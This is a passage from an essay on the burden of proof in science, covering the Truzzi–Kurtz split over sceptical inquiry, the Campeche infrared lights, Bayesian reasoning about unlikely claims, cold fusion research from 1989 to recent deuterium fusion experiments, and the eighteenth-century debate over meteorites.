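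Truzzi was nearly as hard on believers. Cesare Lombroso, an Italian criminologist, had defended the medium Eusapia Palladino by saying that the existence of wigs doesn't disprove the existence of real hair. Truzzi objected that some believers cling to any unexplained evidence, as though critics had to disprove every piece ever offered. By Truzzi's standard, Price had a burden of proof in 1955 that he couldn't meet, and Betty Markwick met it in 1978.

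### A split among the sceptics

Truzzi had been arguing about this for ten years. In 1976 he and the philosopher Paul Kurtz became co-chairmen of the new Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal. Kurtz's *CSICOP at Twenty* (1996) reprints parts of its founding statement, which Quine signed. In it, the committee promised to examine claims "openly, completely, objectively, and carefully" rather than reject them before inquiry. The committee also reported that many people saw a need "to organize some strategy of refutation". The two aims are compatible, but a magazine meant for examining claims would differ from one meant for refuting them.

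Truzzi edited the committee's magazine, *The Zetetic*, and wanted a scholarly journal in which believers and critics answered each other, but the Executive Council wanted a popular magazine that put the sceptical case. Kurtz (2001) explains in *My Personal Involvement* that believers already had hundreds or perhaps thousands of publications, while sceptics had almost none. After a vote of no confidence, Truzzi gave up the editorship and the co-chairmanship on 10 August 1977, and he left the committee on 29 October.

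In his resignation letter, which Skeptic (2014) quotes, he wrote that his goals had included "objective inquiry prior to judgment". He also complained that the committee's ordinary fellows had no vote and that its policies weren't clearly separate from those of the American Humanist Association. So the quarrel was partly about how Kurtz ran the organisation.

The committee hired a new editor and renamed its magazine *Skeptical Inquirer*. In 1978 Truzzi started *Zetetic Scholar*, whose consulting editors included believers and sceptics. The argument continued there, and in *Zetetic Scholar No 02* he announced that the science writer Martin Gardner had resigned from the board over what was appropriate for discussion.

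Both men put their case to the *New York Times* that June. *Skeptics Criticized on Paranormal Issue* (Rensberger, 1978) reports Kurtz as saying that they mainly disagreed about how much effort to put into reaching the public. He argued that when a paranormal claim gets wide attention, the sceptical position should too. Truzzi wanted to build a credible body of contrary evidence before denouncing anything in public. But he also said he didn't doubt that "99 percent of occultism is empirically false", so he and Kurtz can't have disagreed much about what was true.

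Kurtz had a good reason to publish a one-sided magazine, since readers could easily find the other side. But a belief's popularity doesn't reduce the evidence a critic needs before calling somebody a fraud. Kurtz also investigated the paranormal through a course he taught four times, in which his students ran nearly 100 tests and got no positive results. He never published the tests, so nobody outside the course could evaluate them.

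### Stars over Rome

Pigliucci, a columnist for *Skeptical Inquirer*, thinks Truzzi chose the wrong kind of scepticism, that of the Greek philosopher Pyrrho. Pyrrho's followers held that for any argument on a matter that isn't evident, somebody can produce an equally good one on the other side, and concluded that we should suspend judgement on all such matters.

Pigliucci accepts this for some questions. If somebody argues that the number of stars visible from Rome on a clear midsummer night is even, it is easy to argue just as well that the number is odd. But if somebody argues that quantum mechanics is a reliable theory, nobody can produce a comparable argument that it isn't. Suspending judgement there would be foolish, because the prior odds are so lopsided. They are lopsided because of decades of successful predictions, but prior odds often arise this way: the posterior odds from old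 evidence are the prior odds for the next piece. Pigliucci thinks that the odds are just as lopsided *against* telepathy and alien visitors, so we may say that the next report is very likely bunk. (He adds that we needn't investigate it either, which is a separate question.)

He therefore prefers the Academic sceptics, named after Plato's Academy. Carneades and Cicero held that claims can be more or less persuasive, so a person can lean strongly towards one side without being certain. Truzzi had considered and rejected Academic scepticism, but he meant a different doctrine by it. Following the historian Richard Popkin, he described the Academics as asserting that nothing can be known.

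Pigliucci says that Truzzi's scepticism came from Pyrrho "whether he realized it or not". Truzzi knew of the connection by 1987, when he wrote that he had chosen "zetetic" as an old, uncontroversial word for a sceptical inquirer and had learned only later that it was first applied to Pyrrho's followers. But in the same article he wrote that science gives unproved claims "low priority and low probability", which is much closer to Carneades than to Pyrrho. Truzzi didn't treat telepathy as a toss-up, so Pigliucci's argument against treating every unproved claim that way, though sound, doesn't apply to him.

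### Lights over Campeche

Pigliucci agrees with Truzzi that critics need evidence for their own explanations, and gives an example in which they had none. On 5 March 2004, the crew of a Mexican military aircraft were looking for drug smugglers when their infrared camera recorded up to eleven bright objects that they couldn't see with their own eyes. Jaime Maussan, a broadcaster who promotes UFO stories, presented the video to the press on 11 May.

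Within days, Mexican scientists and astronomy enthusiasts proposed explanations for the lights. Sheaffer (2004), in *The Campeche, Mexico 'Infrared UFO' Video*, lists weather balloons, electrical flashes in the atmosphere, ball lightning, sparks of plasma and meteor fragments. Pigliucci describes these critics as confident, although in Sheaffer's account they said only that the lights "might" or "could" be balloons or a meteor. All the explanations were wrong, and some were themselves strange. In 1987 Truzzi had used a UFO that "was actually a giant plasma" as an example of a counter-explanation so extraordinary that it might need stronger evidence than usual.

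The lights were gas flares on oil platforms in the Bay of Campeche. Pigliucci credits Sheaffer with discovering this, but Sheaffer says some sceptical analysts had identified the flares by 20 May. On 26 May Alejandro Franz, a former pilot in a Mexican UFO research group, independently reached the same conclusion.

The flares were a claim too, and this time the critics supplied evidence:

- Sheaffer worked out where the camera was pointing. Near the end of the video the moon rises, at a compass bearing of about 75°, with the camera aimed 5° to the left of the aircraft's nose. The aircraft was therefore heading about 80°, slightly north of east. The main lights were 134° to the left of the nose, at a bearing of about 306°. That is roughly north-west, towards the largest group of platforms.
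- Smith, in *The Mexican Air Force UFO Affair*, used satellite images to locate each flare and modelled what the camera should have seen. The ten lights in the most complicated part of the video matched ten flares on three platforms. They were 110 to 120 miles away, just inside the horizon at that height.
- Years later, a contributor to the forum thread *Mexican Air Force UFO Video?* found satellite records of heat sources in the oil field on the day of the flight.

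Some details remain uncertain. The camera's readings seemed to place the lights slightly above the horizon, and Smith could only assume that the aircraft's tilt accounted for this. A few other lights in the video may have been aircraft or reflections.

The early guesses did some damage, because UFO enthusiasts enjoyed mocking them and then mocked the right answer in the same way, as "invisible, flying oil wells". Sheaffer says the critics could simply have said that they didn't yet have enough information but expected an ordinary explanation.

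A guess is enough to answer some arguments. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, call such guesses "promissory notes" and say that sceptics often can't be expected to provide more. Their example is the creationist argument that some organs are too complex to have evolved. Creationists who argue this are claiming that no evolutionary route is possible, so a biologist can answer them by describing a possible route, without showing that the organ evolved that way. The biologist would need much more evidence to claim that it did.

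### Not proved, but probably false

Sheaffer's advice is to suspend judgement about each particular explanation while expecting the true one to be ordinary. A calculation shows why this is consistent. Suppose a woman guesses hidden cards so well that luck would produce her score only once in 1,000 experiments. Telepathy would certainly produce it, and so would cheating, accidental cues or badly shuffled cards. For simplicity, assume that these are the only possibilities and that only one of them is at work:

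| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of such a score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Telepathy** | 0.1% | Certain | 3.1% |
| **Cheating** | 1% | Certain | 31.3% |
| **Accidental cues** | 1% | Certain | 31.3% |
| **Bad shuffling** | 1% | Certain | 31.3% |
| **Luck** | 96.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0% |

The score is evidence for telepathy and makes it about 31 times as probable as before, but telepathy is still about 97% likely to be false. So Truzzi could call the claim "not proved" and Pigliucci could call it "probably false", and both would be right.

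A critic who says only that the explanation is ordinary will be right 97% of the time. But a critic who says that the woman cheated will be wrong more than two times in three, even though cheating is ten times as likely as telepathy. To support that accusation, the critic would need more evidence, such as a marked card.

Which of Quine's two categories fits a probability of 3% depends on how sure a person must be to believe something. Someone who accepts these figures *disbelieves* that the woman is telepathic if 95% certainty is enough for belief, but is a *nonbeliever* if belief takes 99%. Truzzi used both descriptions. Psi Encyclopedia's *Marcello Truzzi* quotes a 2001 exchange in which Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic*, called him a fence-sitter. Truzzi replied that he personally "strongly" disbelieved in psychic abilities, but that scientifically they remained "unproven". Much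 of the quarrel between the two camps is about which of these to say first.

They do disagree about whether a sceptic has anything to prove. Truzzi said a true sceptic makes no claim and so has no burden of proof. But a sceptic who gives telepathy a probability of 0.1% should be able to say why it isn't 10%, because at 10% the same score would make telepathy the most likely explanation.

The burden of proof can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Pigliucci and Boudry call the burden *evidential* when the two possible errors are equally bad, and *prudential* when one would do more harm. Courts presume that a defendant is innocent because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. A public accusation of fraud could also harm an innocent person, so a critic who thinks somebody probably cheated may still have good reason to look for proof before saying so.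 By contrast, a regulator may ask for evidence that a new food additive is safe before anyone has shown that it is harmful.

### Whose claim is the extraordinary one?

Many sceptics say that the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the positive claim. Pigliucci and Boudry reject this rule, because a little rewording turns a positive claim into a negative one. "Every UFO sighting has some cause other than alien craft" means the same as "no alien craft has ever come here". Some negative claims also clearly carry the burden. A person who denies that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in concentration camps has to produce evidence, because historians have already produced evidence that they did.

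*Burden Of Proof* (1998), a study of media debates about astrology, parapsychology and ufology, describes another rule, which gives the burden to whoever challenges accepted opinion. If two people disagree about whether 2 + 2 is 4 or 5, the one who says 5 has to argue for it. This works well until the two sides disagree about which opinion is accepted. At a conference of ufologists, for example, the person who doubts that aliens have visited is the challenger.

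Suppose a ufologist starts with even odds that alien craft visit the earth, and an astronomer with odds of 1:1,000,000. They agree that a new sighting is ten times as likely if such visits happen as if they don't. The ufologist's odds rise to 10:1 and the astronomer's to 1:100,000. The ufologist can say that it would be extraordinary for so many witnesses to be mistaken, and the astronomer can say that it would be extraordinary for anyone to have crossed interstellar space. Like the two readers of Mrs Stewart's score, they disagree because they started with different odds. Quoting the maxim won't change that, so they have to argue about their starting odds.

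Pigliucci and Boudry would settle this by asking the relevant experts, who think alien visits are extremely improbable. If ufologists reply that they are experts too, Pigliucci and Boudry answer that they haven't persuaded other scientists of their expertise. Deferring to experts is sensible for an outsider who can't judge the matter. But it gives ufologists no reason to change their minds, and critics might give the same answer to the founders of a sound new science.

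The experts' reasons are more useful. The distances between stars are vast, and we know of no practical way to cross them. Frequent visits should also have left some wreckage or clear footage by now. Pigliucci and Boudry point out that missing evidence counts against a claim only if we would expect to have found it. Few animals leave fossils, so gaps in the fossil record are a poor argument against evolution. Decades of blurry photographs, however, are a fairly good argument against regular landings.

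The ufologist's even odds probably rest on the sightings that nobody has explained. Pigliucci and Boudry say that even committed sceptics fail to identify up to 10% of the sightings they investigate. But some sightings would stay unexplained even if no alien had ever come here, because witnesses are vague and records go missing. If nobody had thought of the oil field, the Campeche lights might still be unexplained. To defend his starting odds, the ufologist would have to estimate how many unexplained sightings there would be without alien visits, and show that the real number is much larger.

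## Can rejecting a hypothesis in advance stop the research that would test it?

Pigliucci estimates that the next report of telepathy or alien visitors is very likely bunk. He then adds that such reports "do not actually need to be investigated" until the people making them can offer extraordinary evidence. That is reasonable if they can get the evidence on their own. A psychic who says she can name hidden cards needs only a pack of cards and an honest witness. But testing some claims takes a laboratory, trained staff and years of work, so nobody can produce the evidence until somebody funds the investigation.

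ARPA-E (2022), an agency of the US Department of Energy that funds risky energy research, described this problem in the field of low-energy nuclear reactions, the name researchers now prefer for cold fusion and related effects. The agency called the situation a "stalemate", in which a lack of money prevented the rigorous results that would have attracted money. For an improbable claim of any kind, the loop runs roughly as follows:

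1. Scientists give the claim very low prior odds, often for good reasons.
2. Funders prefer projects that look more likely to succeed, journals turn down papers on the subject, and anyone who works on it risks their reputation.
3. Few good researchers stay. Those who do have little equipment and hear little informed criticism, so their results are weak.
4. Weak results barely change the odds, and the next applicant gets the same answer as the last.

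A lack of good evidence counts against a claim only if somebody has looked for it properly. People overlook this when they say, after twenty years without good evidence, that somebody would have found some by now if the claim were true. This mistake can discourage research even further. But the lack of research doesn't make the claim more likely to be true, since rejecting claims in advance holds back research on real and imaginary effects alike.

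### The right to ignore a claim

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that nobody should block the way of inquiry. In 1987, Truzzi applied this rule even to perpetual-motion machines. He wrote that working on one is almost certainly a waste of time, but that calling it *absolutely* a waste of time breaks Peirce's rule. A scientist who tries to build one may be doing "stupid science", but not necessarily pseudoscience.

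Truzzi thought scientists were free to set their own priorities and didn't owe their time to a stranger with a wild idea. He asked only that those who do examine such an idea treat it fairly and admit whatever merit the evidence has. Peirce also wrote about the economics of research, and thought that when to test a hypothesis should depend partly on the cost of testing it.

Scientists have strong reasons to leave most wildly improbable claims untested. Most are false, there are too many to test, and a laboratory that spends a year on one gives up whatever else it might have found. Pigliucci and Truzzi therefore agree about most of what a busy scientist may do. A scientist who declines to study telepathy blocks nobody, but one who ridicules colleagues for studying it obstructs the research by discouraging anyone else who might be curious. Refusing to fund the research is harder to judge, because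 one funder's refusal leaves others free to pay, but if all funders reason alike, the work stops.

Truzzi also noticed that claimants can make their own position worse. A researcher who presents an odd result merely as a correlation needs less evidence to be believed, but the result looks too unimportant to follow up. So the researcher stresses how revolutionary the result would be, and scientists respond by asking for more evidence. The researcher then looks for support from the public or from occultists, which annoys the scientists further. Truzzi called this a spiral, and thought critics should escape it by examining the best evidence for the most modest version of the claim.

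### Worth testing, though probably false

Philosophers of science distinguish accepting a hypothesis from pursuing it, which means working on it or testing it. Larry Laudan, who did much to establish the distinction in the 1970s, argued that scientists can reasonably work on a theory that has less support than its rivals if it is solving problems faster. His argument helps a young theory only if it already has some successes, so it doesn't help scientists decide whether to pursue a claim that nobody has properly tested. That decision depends on the resources a test would need and what it might find.

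Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. A test costs $1 million and will detect the effect 80% of the time if it is real. If the claim is true and the test detects it, the discovery is worth $10 billion. The expected gain in dollars, before subtracting the cost, is

$$0.001 \times 0.8 \times 10{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 8{,}000{,}000$$

That is eight times the cost, so a funder who is 99.9% sure the claim is false still has good reason to pay for the test. If the prior probability is 1 in 10 million, the same calculation gives $800, and the funder should refuse. The test breaks even at a probability of 1 in 8,000.

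Now suppose that the test also gives a positive result 5% of the time when the claim is false. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05, or 16:1, which raises the probability from 0.1% to only about 1.6%. Nobody should accept the claim on that basis, but it is an excellent reason to test it again. The table shows how the decision changes with the results, treating each new test as though it could deliver the whole payoff:

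| Results so far | Probability of the claim | Expected gain from another test | Worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1 in 1,000 | $8 million | Yes |
| **One positive** | 1.6% | $126 million | Yes |
| **Two positive** | 20% | $1.6 billion | Yes |
| **One negative** | 1 in 4,700 | $1.7 million | Yes |
| **Two negative** | 1 in 22,500 | $355,000 | No |

The funder can therefore test a claim without committing to it forever, because two failures are enough to stop. The tests are still worth funding when the standard for belief is strict. Suppose nobody will accept the claim until it has passed four tests in a row, which would make it about 98% likely if the tests don't share a flaw. A true claim would pass all four 41% of the time, so the expected gain falls to $4.1 million. But the expected cost of the whole series is only about $1.05 million, because nearly all false claims fail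 the first test.

The weak point in this argument is the payoff, which enthusiasts can make as large as they like. Somebody who values a discovery at $100 trillion can justify a $1 million test with a 1 in 10 million chance of success, and an inventor of perpetual-motion machines would say that free energy forever is worth at least that. One answer is that the prior probability of perpetual motion is far below 1 in 10 million, since it would contradict one of the best-tested laws in physics. Another is that the test's expected gain has to exceed both its cost and the expected gain from anything else the funder could do with the money. Spending $1 million on better solar cells, for example, might have an expected gain of more than $8 million.

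Funders can also make different decisions about the same research without disagreeing about the evidence. Truzzi pointed out that psychologists might sensibly ignore parapsychology while a military agency paid for it, because the agency had more to lose by missing a real effect. Officials could therefore fund secret research on psychic powers without believing in them, and people who took the research as a sign of belief were mistaken.

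### Should journals publish unlikely findings?

Journals can strengthen or weaken the loop. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* (2021), Richard Shiffrin, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and seven colleagues debate whether unlikely findings should have to meet a higher standard to be published.

The debate began with an experiment in which honeybees saw a pattern of shapes and then chose between two others. If the shapes were yellow, a bee got sugar for choosing the pattern with one *more* shape than the first, and bitter quinine for choosing the other. If the shapes were blue, the correct pattern had one *fewer*. Bees could have learned this by memorising examples, so the experimenters then tested them with a number of shapes that no first pattern had contained in training. The bees applied the rule to the new number, and the experimenters concluded that bees could add and subtract.

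Shiffrin, a psychologist at Indiana University, found this hard to believe but leaned towards publishing such reports anyway. He reads the maxim as a standard for *establishing* a claim, which usually happens after a long series of tests. He would accept many false leads to get a few important discoveries. Wagenmakers, one of Bem's critics, replied that journals usually demand strong claims, that false ones are almost impossible to remove once they are in print, and that researchers would be chasing "gaggles of wild geese". He cited as evidence a project that repeated 31 studies from the journal that had published Bem. Thirty of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only six of the repeats did.

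Those figures are alarming, but they are a much better argument for raising the ordinary standard of evidence than for setting a special one for strange claims. The 31 studies were a roughly random selection from a leading journal, and few readers would have called most of them extraordinary. An editor who demanded extra evidence only for findings like Bem's would have let most of the failures through.

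A special standard would also need someone, perhaps reviewers, to decide which claims are extraordinary. Wagenmakers suggested that journals create a section called "Speculation" for them. Marco Zorzi, who studies how people and machines process numbers, objected that he hadn't found the honeybee result surprising, because basic number skills can emerge even in artificial neural networks with nearly random wiring.

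Mary Murphy, a social psychologist, worried about whose claims would have to meet the higher standard. She cited experiments in which readers rated the same abstracts higher in quality when they carried a man's name, and evidence that women presenting research face more hostile and patronising questions. Shiffrin agreed, and added that a strict standard would probably make the problem worse, because it requires reviewers to make fine judgements about whether the evidence is sufficient, and bias can sway those judgements most easily.

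Jonathon Crystal, who studies animal memory, used his own work to show what lenient publication can achieve. He had published evidence that rats know when they don't know something. Other researchers then built a simple model that lacked this ability but still reproduced the main features of his data. Crystal ran the model himself and changed his mind. His claim was probably wrong, but publishing it led to a better understanding of what such experiments can show, in monkeys as well as rats.

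Richard Morey made the most useful proposal, which was to publish results separately from claims. Researchers would report the methods and basic results of every experiment they run, including the failures, to help other scientists decide what to pursue. They would save broad claims, which help scientists decide what to believe, for later articles that draw many results together. Nobody would have to decide in advance what counts as extraordinary. The proposal would also answer a complaint from Joachim Vandekerckhove, who said he couldn't judge the honeybee research because he could see only the published studies.

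### Five weeks in 1989

Cold fusion shows how the loop can last for decades. Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen, and two deuterium nuclei release a great deal of energy when they fuse. But the nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so fusion normally requires enormous temperatures. On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved fusion on a tabletop. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, to force the deuterium into a palladium electrode. They said the apparatus gave off more heat than chemistry could explain.

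Deming considers Fleischmann and Pons's claim of cold fusion merely novel, but physicists had strong reasons to doubt it. Ordinary deuterium fusion releases a neutron about half the time, so fusion that generated a watt of heat should have produced nearly a trillion neutrons a second. That much radiation would have killed anyone who stayed close to the apparatus, but Fleischmann and Pons were in good health.

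At a physics meeting in Baltimore on 1 May, speakers from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) attacked the cold fusion experiment. David Goodstein, a physicist at Caltech, later wrote that this had excluded cold fusion from mainstream science after only five weeks. Critics said that hot spots in the liquid could have distorted the heat measurements, that the cell might have stored chemical energy and released it later, and that there were too few control experiments.

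The official review of cold fusion was milder. ARPA-E's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021) describes a Department of Energy panel of 25 members who worked for six months and visited six laboratories. The panel found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would lead to a useful source of energy, and it advised against special funding. But it favoured modest support for well-designed experiments within existing programmes. Its co-chairman, the physicist Norman Ramsey, threatened to resign unless the report opened with a statement that nobody could yet declare all the claims proved or disproved, and the panel gave in. In effect, the panel disbelieved the claims for most practical purposes but still supported a little research into them.

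On the first anniversary of the press conference, David Lindley, an associate editor of *Nature*, asked whether "a little unqualified vituperation" would have finished cold fusion off sooner. He was recommending a way to discourage people from working on the subject, which goes further than judging the evidence to be bad.

In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) tell this history from the other side. They call their account "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased. Two of them belong to a research team funded by ARPA-E, and the third, the philosopher Huw Price, has defended the field for years. They make two main complaints about the events of 1989.

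The first is that most of the failed replications didn't repeat the original experiment. Fleischmann and Pons had published few details, so other laboratories had to improvise. The physicist Peter Hagelstein recalls them saying that only 10–20% of their electrodes produced excess heat, while a well-known failed attempt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested one electrode. If the true rate was 10%, a test of one electrode would find nothing nine times out of ten, and a laboratory would need to test 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once. A failure with one electrode therefore hardly lowers the odds that the effect is real.

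This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but the missing details were the claimants' fault. When an effect comes and goes for unknown reasons, supporters can dismiss any negative experiment as one that merely hadn't worked, as Ramsey pointed out in his preamble. Michael McKubre, who spent decades in the field, knew of only one exact replication of the original apparatus. It reportedly produced excess heat, but one success is weak evidence in a field that seldom publishes its failures.

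Their other complaint is that, because clean, cheap energy would be so valuable, the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence *against* cold fusion, rather than convincing evidence *for* it. They are right that the payoff matters, and the panel's report never mentions what would be lost by wrongly dismissing the claim. But their test is much too generous. Hardly any promise of free energy starts out with convincing evidence against it, so a government that followed the rule would have to fund them all. The payoff has to be multiplied by the probability of getting it. For example, if cold fusion would be worth $1 trillion and a $10 million programme had an even chance of detecting it, the programme would be worth its cost if the probability that cold fusion was real was above 1 in 50,000. A physicist could therefore have thought cold fusion almost certainly false and still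 have voted to fund the programme.

Some physicists did take this middle position. Edward Teller, who helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, called cold fusion "a very unclear and low probability road into a thoroughly new area" and argued for continuing the research as pure science. Julian Schwinger, who had won a Nobel Prize for quantum electrodynamics, took Fleischmann and Pons's interpretation as a working hypothesis and asked whether any mechanism could produce nuclear energy in that way. When he submitted a paper proposing experiments to test his idea, the reviewers for *Physical Review Letters* complained that he hadn't proved its assumptions, applying a standard for belief to a paper about what to test. Schwinger resigned from the American Physical Society, which publishes the journal, over what he called the reviewers' "contempt".

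### The reputation trap

Huw Price calls what happened to cold fusion research a "reputation trap". Slashdot's *Cold Fusion and the Reputation Trap* quotes him as saying that other scientists avoid the subject "for fear of falling in". Researchers already in the trap look disreputable, so nobody listens when they try to argue their way out.

Goodstein described much the same thing in 1994, calling cold fusion "a pariah field" whose papers almost never appeared in refereed journals and so never received normal criticism. Its researchers felt besieged and avoided criticising each other, for fear of helping their enemies. He wrote that "crackpots flourish" under these conditions, which makes matters worse for the serious researchers. In 1993 he had watched his friend Francesco Scaramuzzi, an Italian physicist, give a careful talk to the physics faculty in Rome. Scaramuzzi reported that new experiments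 had answered the main criticisms from 1989, and that the heat appeared reliably once there were at least 85 deuterium atoms for every 100 of palladium. In Goodstein's account, the professors listened politely and came away sad that such a good scientist was still obsessed with cold fusion.

The trap is real, but it isn't the only reason cold fusion has struggled. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) replies to Price that nobody had ever detected the gamma rays the process should produce, and that this alone puts cold fusion in strong doubt. McKubre also blamed secrecy within the field for holding back progress, admitting in 2017 that he and many of his colleagues had concealed results in the hope of fame or profit.

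The rejection of cold fusion did not completely stop research on it. In 2004 the Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to reassess the evidence. A third of them were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions, and nearly all thought that funding agencies should consider good individual proposals, although some researchers say that the money never came. In 2009 the television programme *60 Minutes* sent the physicist Rob Duncan to inspect a laboratory in Israel. He arrived a sceptic and left believing that the excess heat was real. Afterwards an angry professor telephoned him and, by Duncan's account, refused to go through the data. But Duncan kept his post as a university vice-chancellor, and a donor gave $5.5 million for a cold fusion institute at his university.

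In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), Price extends the argument to warnings about catastrophic new technologies. Such dangers are novel and hard to study, so the people who raise them may look like cranks, but dismissing a true warning could be disastrous. As before, the harm has to be multiplied by its probability.

### What the renewed research found

In 2015 Google began funding new cold fusion experiments, which eventually involved about 30 researchers and were kept confidential until 2019. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) reported no evidence of the effect. According to Physics World, none of 420 samples of nickel powder gave off excess heat. Another team spent weeks repeating a 1990s experiment said to have produced tritium, a by-product of fusion, and found no increase. But the researchers had great difficulty creating the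 conditions in which cold fusion is supposed to happen, so they didn't consider the question closed. As in the 1989 dispute, a negative result lowers the odds of cold fusion by less when the test may not have created the right conditions.

The programme changed the field's reputation more than the likelihood that cold fusion is real. *Nature*, which had published a farewell to cold fusion in 1990, published the results. The European Union gave nearly €10 million to two projects, one of which cited Google's interest in its description. In 2023 ARPA-E put $10 million into eight more. ISCMNS's *U.S. Department of Energy Announces $10mm in Funding to Projects Studying LENR* quotes the agency's director, Evelyn Wang, as saying that the teams would find out whether the area showed promise or "we conclusively show that it does not".

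ARPA-E encouraged its teams to look for nuclear particles before they looked for heat. Small errors can easily look like excess heat, and heat alone isn't enough to identify its source. Fusion of two deuterium nuclei can release a proton with an energy of about 3 million electronvolts, which chemical reactions can't produce. Detecting such protons well above the background therefore gives a far higher likelihood ratio for fusion than measuring excess heat does.

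The experiments that followed have found real fusion in metals, but they start it by firing particles at the metal. In August 2025 Curtis Berlinguette's group in Vancouver described a benchtop machine that shoots deuterium ions into one side of a palladium target while an electric current pushes more deuterium in from the other. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) reports that switching on the current raised the fusion rate by 15%. Physicists have produced fusion by bombarding deuterium since 1934, so the new part was the link with electrochemistry. The machine put out about a billionth of a watt for every 15 watts it consumed, according to Nature Asia. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, Ball calls the team vindicated, but by his account they had argued that hydrogen inside palladium was worth studying even if cold fusion was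 impossible.

In December, Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2025) reported a stranger result in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*. They used a similar arrangement with much slower ions, on foils of palladium and titanium. Fusion should become exponentially rarer as the ions slow down, but below about 2,500 electronvolts the rate stopped falling. At the lowest energy, 250 electronvolts, it was more than 10<sup>18</sup> times what theory predicts for bare nuclei. Electrons in a metal were already known to increase fusion by partly shielding the nuclei from each other, but the usual model of this shielding still predicted a rate nearly a billion times too low. The 10<sup>18</sup> ratio is so large partly because the rate predicted for bare nuclei is tiny, and the researchers say the measured rate is still many orders of magnitude too low for producing energy.

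A group in Szczecin, Poland, had already seen the same levelling-off in zirconium. In *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets*, Czerski, Dubey and colleagues (2026) report it in titanium and palladium as well. They infer from the energy of the protons that the fusing nuclei weren't moving with the beam. In their explanation, each incoming ion briefly melts a tiny track through the metal, and deuterium nuclei already inside the track fuse in the heat. They cite Karahadian's experiment as independent confirmation.

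Two laboratories found the levelling-off with different equipment, which makes a simple mistake less likely, so the finding has fairly good support. The explanation for it has less support. To make it work for titanium, Czerski and colleagues have to assume that the shielding in the hot tracks is about fifteen times as strong as the value they measured. Karahadian and colleagues suggest other causes, such as shielding that varies with depth in the foil.

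Neither result shows that Fleischmann and Pons were right. Fleischmann and Pons used no beam, and when Karahadian and colleagues turned theirs off but left the current running, the proton signal fell to background levels. The newer experiment wasn't designed to repeat the 1989 one, and it measured particles, not heat, but it did pack deuterium into palladium by electrolysis, and that alone produced no sign of fusion. Berkeley Lab (2026) is offering a related method that needs no accelerator, but it still requires a radioactive material to bombard the metal, and the laboratory presents it mainly as a controllable source of radiation.

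Messinger and colleagues think it very likely that the gatekeepers of 1989 rejected some interesting new science. The recent experiments partly support this view. But since at least 2001, physicists had been firing deuterium into metals and publishing surprisingly high fusion rates in ordinary physics journals, as research on "electron screening". They could do so partly because they made a much weaker claim, that the rate was higher than expected in an experiment where everyone agreed some fusion would occur.

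## When has the saying been used to close a question, and was that right?

Cold fusion is a poor case for judging whether physicists were right to close the question in 1989, because the answer still isn't fully known. The five disputes below are closer to an answer. In each, scientists responded to a surprising claim with the maxim or something close to it. The claims are that stones fall from the sky, that stars consist mostly of hydrogen, that an impact from space set off a sudden cooling 12,900 years ago, that people can inherit mitochondrial DNA from their fathers, and that the Amazon is home to an unrecognised species of tapir.

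### Stones from the sky

On 13 September 1768, harvesters near Lucé in France heard thunderclaps and a loud hiss from a clear sky, then saw a stone plunge into a field. They found it half buried and too hot to pick up. A priest sent a piece to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris, where three chemists, including the young Antoine Lavoisier, analysed it and concluded that it had not fallen from the sky. *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research* (Marvin, 2007) explains that they thought lightning had struck a piece of sandstone rich in pyrite (an iron sulphide) and melted its surface.

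The chemists had good reasons for low prior odds. Aristotle and Newton had both taught that there were no small bodies in space beyond the moon. Country people across Europe treasured "lightning-stones" said to have fallen in storms, and scholars had shown that most of these were fossils or prehistoric axe heads. The sociologist Ron Westrum points out that nobody wanted to look foolish by accepting another false report.

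The chemists handled the evidence less well. While they were working, they received a second stone, which had reportedly fallen in Normandy and closely resembled the first. A third, from Artois, was essentially identical. Suppose people who thought they had seen a stone fall had just picked up the nearest odd-looking rock, and one odd rock in 20 was of the Lucé type. The chance that both later stones would match the first is then 1 in 400. If all three had come from the same kind of source, we would expect them to match.

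The chemists explained the resemblance by supposing that lightning tends to strike rocks containing pyrite. This was possible, but it implied that each stone should match the rocks around it, and scientists seldom visited the places where stones had fallen. The academy did at least publish a note on the resemblance and invite physicists to send in anything new.

Later critics were less careful. In July 1790 a fireball exploded over south-western France, and stones fell on several villages around Barbotan. Jean Saint-Amans, a naturalist, thought the story absurd and demanded an official statement, apparently not expecting to get one. He soon received a notarised statement, signed by a mayor and his deputy, that at least 300 citizens had seen the stones fall. His friend Pierre Berthelon, who edited a scientific journal, took the testimony as evidence of how gullible country people were, and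 printed a lament that a whole town should try to certify "a physically impossible phenomenon".

The opposition collapsed within a decade or so. In 1794 Ernst Chladni, a German physicist who had trained as a lawyer, compared reports of 18 falls from different centuries. He found them so alike that he believed the witnesses, and he proposed that the stones came from space. That June, hundreds of stones fell near Siena, and so many people saw them that no one in Italy could go on denying that stones fell from the sky. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard reported that stones from several countries contained grains of metal with nickel in them, as did large lumps of iron found far from any mine or volcano. Saint-Amans read a description of such stones, ran to his cabinet and found that he still had one from 1790, which matched the description.

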